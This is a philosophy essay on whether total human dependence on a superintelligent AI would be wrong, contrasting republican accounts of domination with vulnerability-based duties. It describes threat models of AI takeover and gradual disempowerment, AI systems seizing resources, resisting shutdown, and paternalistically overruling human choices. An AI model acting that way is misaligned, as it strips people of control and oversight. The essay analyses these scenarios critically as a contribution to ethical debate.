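# Vulnerability or domination: two accounts of what would be wrong with total human dependence on a superintelligent AI

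## What would it mean for humans to depend wholly on a superintelligent AI?

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, told a journalist that if computers gained control of the systems that keep a society running, people might never get it back. "We would survive at their sufferance," he said. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The remark, reported in the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), later became famous. It describes a future in which humans survive the arrival of a far more intelligent machine but live on whatever terms the machine allows.

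Two bodies of philosophy offer accounts of what would be wrong with that future. Republican political philosophy (named for an old tradition of thought about free citizens, not the American party) holds that people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power over them, even if whoever holds it is gentle. The other starts from vulnerability. Some philosophers in this group argue that those who can affect the weak owe them protection, while others argue that exposure and dependence are part of every human life. Few of these philosophers have written about superintelligence, so what their views imply for Minsky's pets is largely inference.

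The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its usual meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such an AI remains hypothetical, and Minsky's forecast is a reason to be cautious about predicting dates, since he told Darrach that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away.

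Total dependence means that humans go on living, but a superintelligence controls what they need and they cannot leave, resist or replace it. This is much stronger than ordinary reliance. A country that buys all its gas from one neighbour, for example, can still ration it, burn coal or look for another seller.

### Seizure and handover

Humans could arrive at this condition because AI systems took control, or because people gave it to them a piece at a time.

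Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, lays out the usual argument for expecting AI systems to seize power. They may come to outperform people in many fields, outnumber them, and operate inside armies and economies. Some of these systems will pursue goals, and because money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal, systems with very different goals would share a reason to acquire them. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI's goals include any regard for human welfare. Bales doubts that AI systems will seek power insatiably, but he assumes that they acquire a great deal of it and asks what would follow for humans.

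An AI system could seek control over people either to use their labour or to stop them interfering. As Bales points out, a weak system could not get that control, while a very strong one might have no use for human labour and be in no danger from human anger. The argument that an AI would seek control therefore works best for systems of middling strength, and even these might do better by trading with people than by coercing them. A superintelligence would be very strong, so it might have little reason to rule anyone. People would still depend on it, though, if it had taken the land and energy for its own purposes, because they would have to live on what it left them.

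The other route requires no grab for power, and Darrach's article sketched it. Darrach wrote that by 1970, disconnecting the computers would have instantly disrupted American power grids, telephones, airlines and food distribution. The experts he interviewed expected economic planners, then military commanders, then diplomats to hand over more and more decisions to computers, mostly for speed and efficiency.

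*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) develops this sketch into a full argument. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well at present for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. People rarely notice the second reason because they have never seen a system run without them. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to give them a voice, but it would have little reason to do so if its taxes came from AI profits. As AI replaces human workers and decision-makers, both safeguards weaken. Trouble in one system also spreads to the others, for instance when companies that profit from replacing people spend the proceeds on changing laws and opinions. Those who resist replacing people with AI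 lose their place to competitors who do not.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher economic outcome. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may even grow richer, through capital ownership or a basic income, but their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The milder outcome is closer to Minsky's pets. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources to goals it chose.

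Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a serious objection to this as a forecast, which is that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down. Societies in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people have usually interpreted new technologies, organised around them and fought over them. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether humans would notice and coordinate. They explain why resistance would be difficult but don't show that it would fail, and Jedlička doesn't show that it would succeed. We can still ask what would be wrong with total dependence without settling how likely it is.

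The route to dependence does make one moral difference. A handover may have no culprit, unlike a seizure, because someone chose each step for a sensible reason and nobody chose the result. It is also less obvious after a handover that anyone is in charge.

### What humans would have lost

Bales distinguishes several meanings of "loss of power". Power *over* a person is, roughly, the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. Power *to* do things is the capacity to act in a broad range of ways, and Bales is most concerned with one part of it, the capacity to build a flourishing life.

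Having someone else in charge is not always a loss. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who sets the training and decides who plays where. The players consent to this, and the coach does it to develop their skills and careers, so it would be odd to say they have been disempowered. Only *illegitimate* power over others disempowers them, and Bales calls this domination. He names two further losses. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to feed and house themselves, form relationships and build a decent daily life. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

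These losses need not occur together. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other is dominated by definition, but someone can gain power to do things without reducing anyone else's. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients. So an AI that can do vastly more than any human need not leave humans able to do less, and anyone who predicts that it will must explain how. The AI might use its abilities to rule people, for example, or might take resources that they need.

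Bales assumes that the AI systems have no concern for human flourishing, so his argument does not cover a kind superintelligence, but his terms can still be applied to one. People who depended totally on a kind superintelligence would be disenfranchised, or would have only as much say over the future as it chose to give them. They might not be incapacitated at all. They could have better medicine than anyone has today, more leisure, and a wider choice of things to do with it. But they could get and keep these goods only through the AI. Philosophers disagree about whether its power over them would be illegitimate, and the answer depends partly on the definitions used.

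### Vulnerability, dependence and domination

In *The role of vulnerability in Kantian ethics*, Formosa analyses vulnerability as a three-place relation in which someone or something is susceptible to some harm from some source, whether or not the harm occurs. The source may be a person, a thing or an event, so a traveller can be vulnerable to robbers and also to a tsunami. When the source is a party with power over the person exposed, the vulnerability is *relational*, and it raises questions that exposure to the weather does not, such as what the stronger party owes.

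To depend on a party is to need it for something. Dependence makes people vulnerable because the party they depend on may fail them. But Formosa argues that vulnerability is broader than dependence, and he criticises the political theorist Robert Goodin for tying it to dependence, since people are also vulnerable to attack by strangers they need nothing from. A superintelligence in full control would make humans vulnerable in both ways, because it could withhold what they need and could attack them.

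Vulnerability comes in degrees. Formosa distinguishes a broad use of the word, which covers every human being, from a narrow use, which covers only those much more exposed than others, such as children or prisoners. The narrow use is hard to apply to total dependence on a superintelligent AI because it compares some humans with others, whereas in this case all humans would be exposed and the AI would be safe.

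Being vulnerable to harm is not objectionable in itself. Formosa points out that people could protect themselves from disloyalty by having no friends, but that they would lose more than they gained. An account based on vulnerability must therefore explain what is objectionable about the particular vulnerability that comes with total dependence on a superintelligent AI.

Domination, in the republican sense, is being subject to another agent's uncontrolled power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not the agent ever uses it. Power is uncontrolled, or "arbitrary" in older republican texts, when those subject to it cannot check it. *Digital Domination* (2025) adopts a 1996 formulation by Philip Pettit, the leading contemporary republican, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other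 is in a position to make. Unused power counts because the definition requires only the capacity to interfere. The definition also requires an agent, so a tsunami cannot dominate anyone. Bales uses the term more loosely, since he stays mostly neutral about what makes power illegitimate, whereas republicans hold that power is illegitimate when the people who live under it do not control it.

Minsky's remark contains both complaints. People who need luck are at risk, because the machines might decide against keeping pets or might keep them badly. And even if their luck never ran out, people would still have a master, because they would live only as the machines allowed. Whether one or both of these complaints are right affects what one should want from the people who build AI. A machine that was certain to treat people well would remove the risk of harm, but it would still be their master.

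### Four cases

In real life, danger and subjection usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them a person is objecting to. Four imaginary cases separate the two. In each, a superintelligent AI controls the supply of food, energy, medicine and money. People live equally comfortable lives in all four, so any difference in how we judge the cases must come from something other than people's present comfort.

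The *kind keeper* could harm people but does not want to. It could cut off their supplies or confine them tomorrow, and only its own character would prevent it. Bales mentions several ways a powerful AI might come to have such a character: its makers might succeed, imperfectly, in setting its goals; training might leave it with firm prohibitions on harming people; or it might reflect on what it has reason to do and conclude that it should care. He does not rely on any of them, and the case requires only that one has worked so far.

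The *fixed keeper* has the same power, but its builders made it so that it can never want to harm anyone. This is a strong stipulation. Darrach raised the worry that a computer able to write its own programs could write one that overrode its "ethical" instructions, and by definition this cannot happen to the fixed keeper. Whether anybody could build such a machine is a separate question.

The *mindless system* controls everything people need, but it has no will and no attitude to the people who depend on it. One can imagine it as the result of a long handover: a network of programs that allocate goods and set prices, each adopted because it did its job well, with nobody in charge. It can still hurt people, much as a failed harvest can. Some philosophers would say that every AI is like this. Bales discusses the argument that a system can have goals only if it "gives a damn", which would require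 a body and a place in a social world. He thinks the argument deserves some weight but is not decisive, partly because engineers might one day build systems that do give a damn.

The *removable keeper* is as capable as the others, but humans can in practice switch it off or replace it. The people in this case are therefore not totally dependent, and it serves as a contrast with the other three. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a formal right to override a superintelligent agent is not enough if people cannot exercise it in practice. Legislators can change the mandate of an independent central bank, and occasionally do. It is much less clear how human institutions could keep comparable control over an AI that, by hypothesis, exceeds their abilities.

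When Darrach asked Minsky why people could not simply unplug a machine that got out of hand, Minsky replied that switching off a system that runs a country's economy "is like cutting off its food supply". People can remove the keeper only if they have the stores, a substitute, or the skill to run things themselves that would get them through the following weeks. They must also be able to tell when they should remove it, and the keeper must be unable to stop them.

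Humans must also be the ones who hold the power of removal. Bales suggests that AI systems that respect human flourishing might set up institutions to restrain those that do not. Like people with a kind keeper, the people protected by these institutions would still depend on the goodwill of the systems that maintained the protection.

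## Why do republicans say that even a kind superintelligence would dominate us?

Minsky thought people would be lucky if machines kept them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets, and that people in this position would be slaves. He takes his idea of slavery from the republican theory of freedom that Philip Pettit has developed since the 1990s, so his argument depends on that theory being sound.

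### What Pettit means by domination

*Digital Domination* illustrates the theory with two people who suffer no interference. One is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone, and the other is a spouse who flatters a bad-tempered partner to keep the peace. Republicans say both are unfree, because each lives under somebody who could interfere at any moment. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to ancient Rome, where *dominatio* meant the relationship that made a slave dependent on the will of a master, or *dominus*. However much latitude a master gave them, slaves lacked the free citizen's ability to make a standard range of choices whatever anyone else wished.

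In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, which Sparrow quotes, Pettit changed only one phrase in his 1996 definition of domination. In the new version, the stronger party can interfere "on an arbitrary basis" rather than with impunity and at will.

On Pettit's 2026 account, an agent interferes in a choice by removing one of the options, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. A guard who locks a door removes the option of leaving. A fine for leaving replaces that option with a costlier one, and a lie about what is outside misrepresents it. Because deception and manipulation count as interference, a superintelligence could interfere without force, by controlling what people believed about their choices.

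In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary when it depended only on the decision of the agent who interfered, so that nothing forced that agent to respect other people's interests as those people judged them. Readers are apt to take "arbitrary" to mean "unreasonable", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports that Pettit now prefers to speak of uncontrolled power. He still separates an arbitrary *power* of interference, meaning an unchecked one, from a power of arbitrary *interference*, which suggests that the interference would be bad. Only the unchecked power matters to his definition, so an AI with unchecked power to interfere could dominate people even if it always had excellent reasons for what it did.

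Frank Lovett, another republican, once defended a weaker standard, under which power stops being arbitrary if public and effective rules constrain it, even when the people subject to it had no say in the rules. He imagined a ruling group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. A superintelligence on which people depended totally would seem to fail even this standard, because Lovett's example depends on the judges, and nobody could enforce a rule against the AI. It could publish rules for itself, but they would last only as long as it chose to keep them.

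On the republican view, free people need not be self-sufficient. Pettit prefers the old word "independency" to "independence", which suggests freedom from every contingency, something nobody has. Farmers depend on rain, but neither rain nor a tsunami can dominate them. If a neighbour gained control of the only river, republicans would object that the farmers now needed the neighbour's permission to farm, even if they got exactly as much water as before. They would not object to total dependence merely because humans could not make the food and energy they needed.

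Pettit adds that a dominator must know about its power. If someone has the means to interfere but does not realise it, Pettit says they have a material power of interfering but not a power of interference. A superintelligence in full control would presumably know about its power. The condition matters more for the mindless system. Pettit's standard for agency is fairly low. A system is an agent if it can reliably achieve some goal across a range of circumstances, guided by its representation of its surroundings, and it need not have feelings. *Digital Domination* reports a stricter view from Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, that algorithms have no wills and therefore cannot dominate, although people may use them to dominate others. The mindless system has no will by stipulation, so republicans should say that it dominates nobody. A real network that pursued targets and modelled its own effects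 on people would be much harder to classify.

Pettit also says that people can have a complaint about domination even when there is no offender, only a bystander, such as the state, that could put things right. So a handover that nobody planned could still end in domination, provided that the AI people came to depend on was an agent.

### Why self-restraint does not end domination

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the central insight of modern republicanism may be its *robustness requirement*, which says that freedom has to survive a change in the powerful party's wishes. To apply it, we suppose that the powerful party now wants to interfere, while everyone's abilities stay the same, and ask whether anything would stop it. Pettit gives the example of an employer who can fire staff for speaking out about the government but lets them say what they like at election time.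 The staff speak without interference, but only by the employer's permission. People under the kind keeper would do everything by permission, because only its character would protect them.

A powerful party therefore cannot end its domination by resolving to behave well, because its resolution would change if its wishes changed. The kind keeper might sincerely promise never to cut off the food supply, but people could rely on the promise only as long as the keeper wanted to honor it. Lovett concludes that self-regulation by the powerful does not even reduce domination. Pettit, in a 2012 book, asked for external checks that remove the option of interfering, replace it, or keep the agent from thinking of it.

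Law is the usual check on power. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife Nora. Pettit argues that Torvald's goodwill would not be enough to free her, even if he regretted having that power. (Niko Kolodny, a critic who objects to inferiority rather than to power as such, would ask less of the law here.) Pettit says good laws protect people just by being there, much as antibodies do. Informal pressure can also work, as when fear of ostracism keeps the rich from using some of their power. But a superintelligence that needed nothing from people would seem to have little reason to mind if they shunned it.

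Some writers think that republicans neglect character. According to the encyclopedia, Melvin Rogers points out that nineteenth-century black American republicans, such as David Walker and Maria Stewart, wanted white Americans to change their attitudes as well as lose their arbitrary power. This is a good reason to think that external checks are not enough, but it does not show that good character could replace them. Rogers treats both as necessary.

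Pettit reserves the serious complaint of domination for power over the *basic liberties*, the choices that matter for a flourishing life in a particular society, because power over one trivial choice hardly makes anyone a master. The basic liberties include managing one's own affairs, meeting other people, moving house and getting material resources. A superintelligence that controlled food, energy, medicine and money would have power over all of them. Pettit thinks people are adequately protected when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on anyone's power to interfere. He calls this the *eyeball test*.

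The test depends on whether people have a reason to be afraid, since a timid free person may feel fear without good reason and a brave slave may feel none. Pettit also allows that people can be dominated without knowing it. Sparrow instead uses the test to find out whether people *feel* dominated, and he assumes that their feelings are usually accurate. Pettit's version suits this question better, because people who had grown up with a kind superintelligence might feel entirely at ease with it.

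### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow addresses researchers who hope to build "friendly AI", meaning an AI that remains sympathetic to humanity and goes on serving, or at least considering, its interests. His case can be set out in steps:

1. People have strong reason to want to be free.
2. People are free only if no agent has the power to interfere in their choices on an arbitrary basis.
3. A superintelligent AI would have the power to interfere in human choices, and humans could not check it.
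4. Friendliness affects what an AI wants to do with its power. It does not take the power away or give humans a check on it.
5. So a friendly superintelligence would still dominate people and make them unfree.
6. So people have strong reason not to want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow also questions whether anyone should do research that might produce such a machine. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become its pets, so he treats the loss of freedom as a very serious harm that other considerations could outweigh.

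Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, uses an analogy with flying to explain why it matters so much whether this is right. People board planes although some crash, because they will probably arrive safely. If even the best possible flight ended in a hijacking and several traumatic days, people could refuse to board without knowing the odds of a crash. In this analogy, Sparrow's conclusion is that friendly AI, supposedly the safe arrival, is the hijacking. Luck notes in passing that this settles the matter only if the alternatives to boarding are no worse.

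Step 3 is true by definition when humans depend totally on the AI, so most of the dispute is about step 4. Sparrow considers three kinds of friendliness that might seem to make the AI's power harmless to freedom.

### An AI that acts only in our interests

Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered with people only for their own good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. Sparrow also argues that interference in our interests is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it. Pettit's 1997 test was whether people could effectively contest a decision that did not reflect their interests or ideas.

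Some interference passes this test. *Digital Domination* repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who may thank a friend for locking up the drink. The example is persuasive because the drinker wants the friend's help. Suppose instead that the kind keeper locks every drinks cupboard in the world because it has correctly worked out that people will be healthier, and nobody can get a key by objecting. People might be better off, but the keeper has acted on its own view of their good instead of theirs. Luck quotes Pettit's 2012 judgement that this kind of paternalism is "an exemplar of domination". A superintelligence might well understand people's interests better than they do, but this would not give them control over what it did with that knowledge.

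Sparrow's reply is sound if one accepts Pettit's definition. But it assumes that control matters in addition to results, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks that good results make power acceptable.

### An AI that asks us first

A more modest AI might find out what people want and carry it out, acting as the executive to their legislature. Sparrow admits that "there is something in this", since people can often use AI as a tool for their own ends. But he says that power is compatible with liberty only if it is "hostage to reason". The powerful party has to listen and give reasons that people accept, and people have to be able to stop it if they remain unconvinced, as citizens can ultimately do by overthrowing a government. An AI that could not be stopped would fail the second condition even if it consulted people, because it would be listening only by choice.

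In Pettit's recent account of the state, a state can dominate its citizens by keeping them inside its borders against their will, by treating individuals differently as it pleases, and by choosing whatever laws it likes for everyone. Citizens guard against these with a constitution they uphold together, independent courts, elections, and the right to contest decisions in public. The resulting decisions need not please everybody, but someone who ends up living next to a new prison should have good reason to think that this was "tough luck" and that the decision could have been made without a hostile will. People who depended totally on a superintelligence would be exposed to all three kinds of power, since they could not leave and would have no institution that could make it follow rules.

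Even with such institutions, people might not know when to object. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* points out that to contest power, people must understand it well enough to tell when an interference is arbitrary. If the AI's reasoning were far beyond them, they could object to particular results but might not know whether the AI had ignored their interests or served them in a way they could not follow. The paper concludes that a permanent gap in understanding calls for new republican theory, because better institutions would not close it.

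### An AI that could never want to harm us

Sparrow's reply is weakest against an AI that never wants to act against humanity. He grants that this case pushes republican intuitions "to their limits". He first applies the robustness requirement, arguing that people would still be subject to the machine's whims because it could harm them if it wanted to. He then says that people would keep their freedom if the AI *could not* act against human interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to.

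This second condition is a problem for Sparrow's argument in the case of the fixed keeper. The keeper would still succeed if it tried, but its builders have made it incapable in the way that Sparrow says would preserve human freedom. He therefore cannot condemn it just because it could harm people if it wanted to.

Sparrow doubts that such a machine is possible. He suggests that an AI with hardwired limits on its desires might not be a real agent, and so might not be genuinely intelligent. Luck replies that most people cannot form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents, though he grants that a much longer list of impossible desires might be different. In any case, the suggestion does not support Sparrow's conclusion, because republicans hold that only agents dominate. If the limited AI is not an agent, it does not dominate the people who depend on it, and they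 are in the same position as those who live with the mindless system.

Sparrow also doubts that humans could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He may well be right. In practice, people who believed they had built a fixed keeper might have built only a kind one, and might be unable to tell the difference. This is a reason not to trust the builders, but it does not show that a real fixed keeper would dominate anyone.

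Sparrow's best point, which he makes briefly, is that a machine with fixed motives might have a fixed idea of human interests that differs from what people themselves think. An AI that can never want to harm anyone may still want to overrule them. It might forbid mountaineering, or arrange marriages it expected to be happy, and regard this as protection. Pettit's remarks about paternalism would then apply in full. So republicans can say that such a machine dominates people whenever it is free to decide what counts as harm. Sparrow does not quite draw this conclusion, but it follows from the theory he uses.

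Suppose, finally, that the builders made the AI unable even to want to override people's choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit accepted in 2012 that an inner force can reduce domination if it *disables* the agent, as a deep-seated neurosis might. An AI that could not form the intention to interfere seems disabled in this sense, so a republican could consistently say that it dominates nobody. Most republicans would probably still want an external check in case the constraint failed or someone changed it, but they could no longer say that people were already dominated.

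Luck thinks Sparrow's argument has an awkward consequence outside AI. The philosopher Richard Swinburne describes God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Humans cannot contest or remove such a being, so by Sparrow's reasoning they should want God not to exist. Anyone who would welcome God's existence has to reject one of Sparrow's premises or find a relevant difference between God and a superintelligent AI. Republicans could accept the consequence, as some critics of religion would. They could also say that a being whose nature rules out wrongdoing lacks the power to do wrong, but then they would have to consider saying the same about the fixed keeper.

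### Is anyone unfree if nobody interferes?

The main rival to republicanism is the "negative" conception of freedom that Isaiah Berlin made famous. On this view, people are free to the extent that others do not obstruct them, so unused power does not take away freedom. A follower of Berlin could conclude that people living with the kind keeper are free because they are doing what they want. Sparrow suspects that this conception has influenced the debate about friendly AI partly because it suits the debate's funders, who already hold great power over others. The conception might still be correct even if he is right about their motives.

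There are serious reasons to deny that a mere capacity to interfere amounts to domination. Matthew Kramer gives the example of gentle giants, who could overpower anyone but never do, and Marilyn Friedman adds people persuasive enough to talk the gullible out of their savings. If having such abilities is enough, domination is everywhere and hardly worth complaining about. Friedman would instead count only actual or attempted arbitrary interference, and she raises the same objection on behalf of carers. Republicans can answer that a giant who lives among neighbours, courts and police does not have the power they mean, because he would be punished for using it. But that answer does not apply to a kind superintelligence, because nobody could punish it.

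Another version of the view also counts probable interference, so people are less free the more likely interference is. This explains a case from Ian Shapiro that is awkward for republicans. A playground bully can beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows that he attacks only black children. It seems odd to say that he dominates the white children just as much. Republicans can respond with a distinction from Pettit's 2026 paper between two grounds for concern. One is the probability of interference, which is far higher for the black children. The other is subjection to somebody's power, which all the smaller children share, since the white children are safe only because of the bully's prejudices.

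Critics sometimes accuse republicans of worrying about mere possibilities. In reply, Pettit distinguishes its being possible *for* an agent to interfere from its being possible *that* an agent might one day gain the power to do so. Strangers in the street might conceivably organise against someone, but until they do, they have no power over that person. Similarly, a superintelligence that nobody has built yet dominates nobody, and how much it should worry people now depends on how likely it is. Once it was in control, it would actually have power over people, even if it never used that power.

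Republicans also point to the spouse who flatters their partner to prevent interference. If only actual or attempted interference takes away freedom, the spouse is free whenever the flattery works, which is hard to believe. But a theorist who counts probable interference can also explain why the spouse is unfree. The partner would very likely interfere if the flattery stopped, so the spouse is not free to stop. Sparrow expects people to pander to a superintelligence as dogs and cats try to please their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while wondering how it will react. This is plausible if people doubt its kindness, but if they had good grounds to trust it, they would not need to flatter it, and the same theorist would count them as almost entirely free.

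Republicans then have to say, as Pettit does, that subjection to another's will is bad in itself, however unlikely interference may be. The strongest support for this claim is the judgement that a kind master's slave is unfree, but real slavery is a poor test of it because so much else is wrong with slavery. Pettit quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that several independent wrongs would each be enough to condemn them. A slave with a kind master is still someone's property and has a lower legal status than free people. Someone who thinks these facts explain what is wrong with the slave's position can condemn slavery without agreeing that the kind keeper makes people unfree.

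## How can one party's vulnerability create a duty for another?

People who doubt that unused power takes away freedom can still think that a superintelligence would owe something to the humans who depended on it. Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) argues for a duty of this kind. Goodin had families, welfare states and foreign aid in mind, so any conclusion about AI extends his view to a new case.

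### Duties that nobody agreed to

Most people think they owe more to their children, friends and clients than to strangers. A common explanation of these *special responsibilities* is that people take them on voluntarily, as when they make a promise. The online essay *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* calls this the voluntaristic model, which Goodin set out to replace. Goodin (1985) points out in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* that people make commitments to only a few others, so the model gives them special responsibilities to only a few. Under this model, a superintelligence that had never promised to look after anyone would owe humans only what strangers owe each other, which might be little more than leaving them alone.

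According to Goodin's *vulnerability principle*, we instead have special responsibilities to protect those whose interests are specially vulnerable to our choices. *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay from the same website, adds that the more vulnerable others are to us, the greater these responsibilities are. Goodin argues for the principle by asking what best explains duties that nearly everyone accepts.

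Consent is a poor explanation of parents' duties. A couple who conceive by accident, and who say from the start that they do not want a child, must still feed the baby or find someone who will. A voluntarist might reply that they accepted this duty when they took the baby home, but then parents could escape it by leaving the baby in the street. The vulnerability principle offers a simpler explanation: parents have the duty because the baby's life depends on what they do.

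Voluntarism looks more plausible for doctors and lawyers, who do make agreements with the people they serve, but an agreement does not settle everything a doctor owes. A patient who cannot judge a treatment has to rely on the doctor's skill and honesty, and a doctor who lied about a diagnosis would do wrong even if the contract allowed it. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* quotes Goodin's general claim that responsibilities to a dependent party "both precede and constrain any bargain" between the two. If so, a superintelligence could not escape its duty by having humans sign a treaty that released it.

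The principle also covers strangers. *The Vulnerability Principle* borrows Peter Singer's example of a small child drowning in a shallow lake. A passer-by who has promised nothing must wade in, but has no comparable duty to a child walking safely along the shore. According to *The Stranger Ethic*, Goodin himself uses vulnerability to explain why ancient societies valued hospitality so highly. Travellers had no inns and depended on whoever lived nearby. Once they could pay for a bed, the duty to take them in weakened, although nobody had withdrawn a promise. The principle would lead us to expect this history, but the history is not decisive evidence for it, because hosts may also have hoped for the same treatment on their own journeys.

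Goodin reasons that if vulnerability explains the duties we already accept, it must also create duties to people far outside our own circle, such as foreigners and future generations, and to animals. Voluntarism has particular difficulty explaining duties to animals, because people can't make agreements with them. If people nonetheless have duties to their pets, Minsky's machines could have duties to the humans they keep as pets.

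*Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* suggests that Goodin may overstate his case. Vulnerability might explain why a sick person ought to have a doctor, but not why a particular doctor must treat them when hundreds of others could. Often that doctor has the duty because they agreed to provide the treatment. The doubt is reasonable, but it matters less for total dependence, because only the AI could help.

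### The condemned man and the hangman

Goodin thinks that when we call people vulnerable, we should be able to say what they are vulnerable to and who could inflict or prevent it. Some agent must have an effective choice about whether the harm happens, and the harm may come from what that agent does or fails to do. Formosa's complaint about Goodin's focus on dependence seems overstated, because *The Vulnerability Principle* quotes a passage in which Goodin includes harm from other people's positive actions.

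Goodin finds it "odd to say that the condemned man is (merely) vulnerable to the hangman" because vulnerability involves a choice. The word suggests that the harm might not happen, but the hanging is certain. Formosa replies that only "merely" is out of place, since the condemned man is vulnerable to the hangman even though he has no chance of escape.

This affects who would have a duty to protect people if a superintelligence were certain to harm them. If the harm were certain because the AI had decided on it, the AI could still act otherwise. It would therefore have an effective choice, and its duty would be as strong as ever. Being able to predict a murder doesn't excuse the murderer. If the harm were certain because the AI's builders had made it incapable of doing anything else, the AI would be more like the trapdoor than the hangman. Goodin's principle would then assign the duty to anyone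 who could still stop it, just as a condemned man is vulnerable, in Goodin's sense, to a governor who can pardon him. If no such person remained, nobody would have a present duty to protect the victims, though people who could have acted earlier would have failed in theirs.

Builders who knew their machine would kill people would be breaking the ordinary duty not to kill, so certainty about the harm does not weaken the case against building it. They would hardly need a principle about vulnerability to see this. The principle is more useful when harm is possible but not certain.

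The kind keeper is a difficult case because nobody expects any harm. Goodin describes vulnerability as being under threat, and *The Vulnerability Principle* reserves *special* vulnerability for people in actual danger, such as the drowning child. People who live with a kind keeper are not in that kind of danger. But the essay also counts prisoners as specially vulnerable because they cannot run away if someone attacks them, without first establishing that their guards are cruel. This seems the better way to apply the principle, because a duty that began only once the keeper had turned against people would begin when the keeper was least likely to honour it.

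### How the duty is shared out

When several people could help, most of the duty falls on whoever can help most. *The Vulnerability Principle* gives the example of a passenger who stops breathing on a plane. A nurse on board has a stronger duty to act than a philosopher who doesn't know how to resuscitate anyone. The passenger's need is the same whichever of them is nearby, so the difference must lie in what each can do. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), adds that some people are better placed to notice when someone needs help, and that some have backup duties, as godparents do if a child's parents fail.

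An invented example shows how the duty can grow. Mara lives on a dry island and needs 30 litres of clean water a week for drinking and cooking. She has no well. At first three neighbours, Anton, Bea and Carl, give her 10 litres each. Bea and Carl could each spare 5 more, so together they could replace Anton's share if he stopped. Then Anton buys Carl's well and gives Mara 20 litres. If he stopped now, Bea could raise her 10 litres to 15, which would cover Mara's drinking but not her cooking. Finally Bea's well almost dries up, so Anton gives Mara 29 litres and Bea gives one.

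We can measure how much of Mara's need depends on Anton by subtracting the most she could get without him from what she needs, then dividing the result by what she needs. In the second stage this is (30 − 15) ÷ 30, or 50%.

| Stage | Anton supplies | Mara could get without Anton | Share of her need that depends on Anton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate wells | 10 litres (33%) | 30 litres | 0% |
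| Anton owns two wells | 20 litres (67%) | 15 litres | 50% |
| Bea's well fails | 29 litres (97%) | 1 litre | 97% |

Anton supplies a third of Mara's water at the start, but she would lose nothing if he stopped, because Bea and Carl could replace it. He still has some responsibility to warn them before he stops, since they can replace his water only if they know, and to step in if one of them fails. By the end he has nearly the whole duty to keep Mara alive. He has promised nothing, and he bought the second well honestly, but neither fact makes her less dependent on him.

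The percentages do not measure how bad the harm would be. Between the second stage and the third, the share that depends on Anton less than doubles, but the likely result if he stops changes from raw food to death. Deciding who should act does not require such exact figures either. Goodin says it is enough to know whether a task is more my responsibility than yours, and that how much more makes no practical difference.

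Bea can no longer supply much water, but she may still be able to influence Anton. This matters because Goodin distinguishes a duty, which requires a particular action, from a responsibility, which requires a result. Someone responsible for feeding a dog need not feed it personally, but they must make sure some arrangement exists, check from time to time that it still works, and change it if it does not. An owner who never checks is irresponsible even if the dog finds food on its own. Similarly, Bea could check that Anton delivers the water and complain to him if he does not.

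Total dependence would put everyone in Mara's position at her last stage, but without even Bea's litre. A superintelligence responsible for people in Goodin's sense would have to watch over their welfare, but it could choose how to protect that welfare. This leaves room for the paternalism republicans object to, since the AI could decide that the best way to protect people was to overrule them.

### When someone could exploit a dependency

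Some kinds of dependence worry Goodin more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* quotes four conditions that he set out in 1988, all of which must hold before a dependency is exploitable:

1. The relationship is one-sided.
2. The weaker party needs what the stronger one supplies.
3. The weaker party depends on that particular supplier.
4. The supplier has discretion over what the weaker party needs.

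Total dependence is one-sided. Early in a handover, people might have some leverage over AI systems that still needed them to build power stations or repair data centres. They would have lost that leverage by the time their dependence was total, because workers who could strike would still have a way to resist. It is even easier to show that people would need the superintelligence, because it would control food, energy and medicine.

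People also have a single supplier by definition, since they cannot replace the AI. They might be better off if several superintelligences competed to serve them, provided that those systems did not act together. Losing the other wells made Mara's position worse for the same reason.

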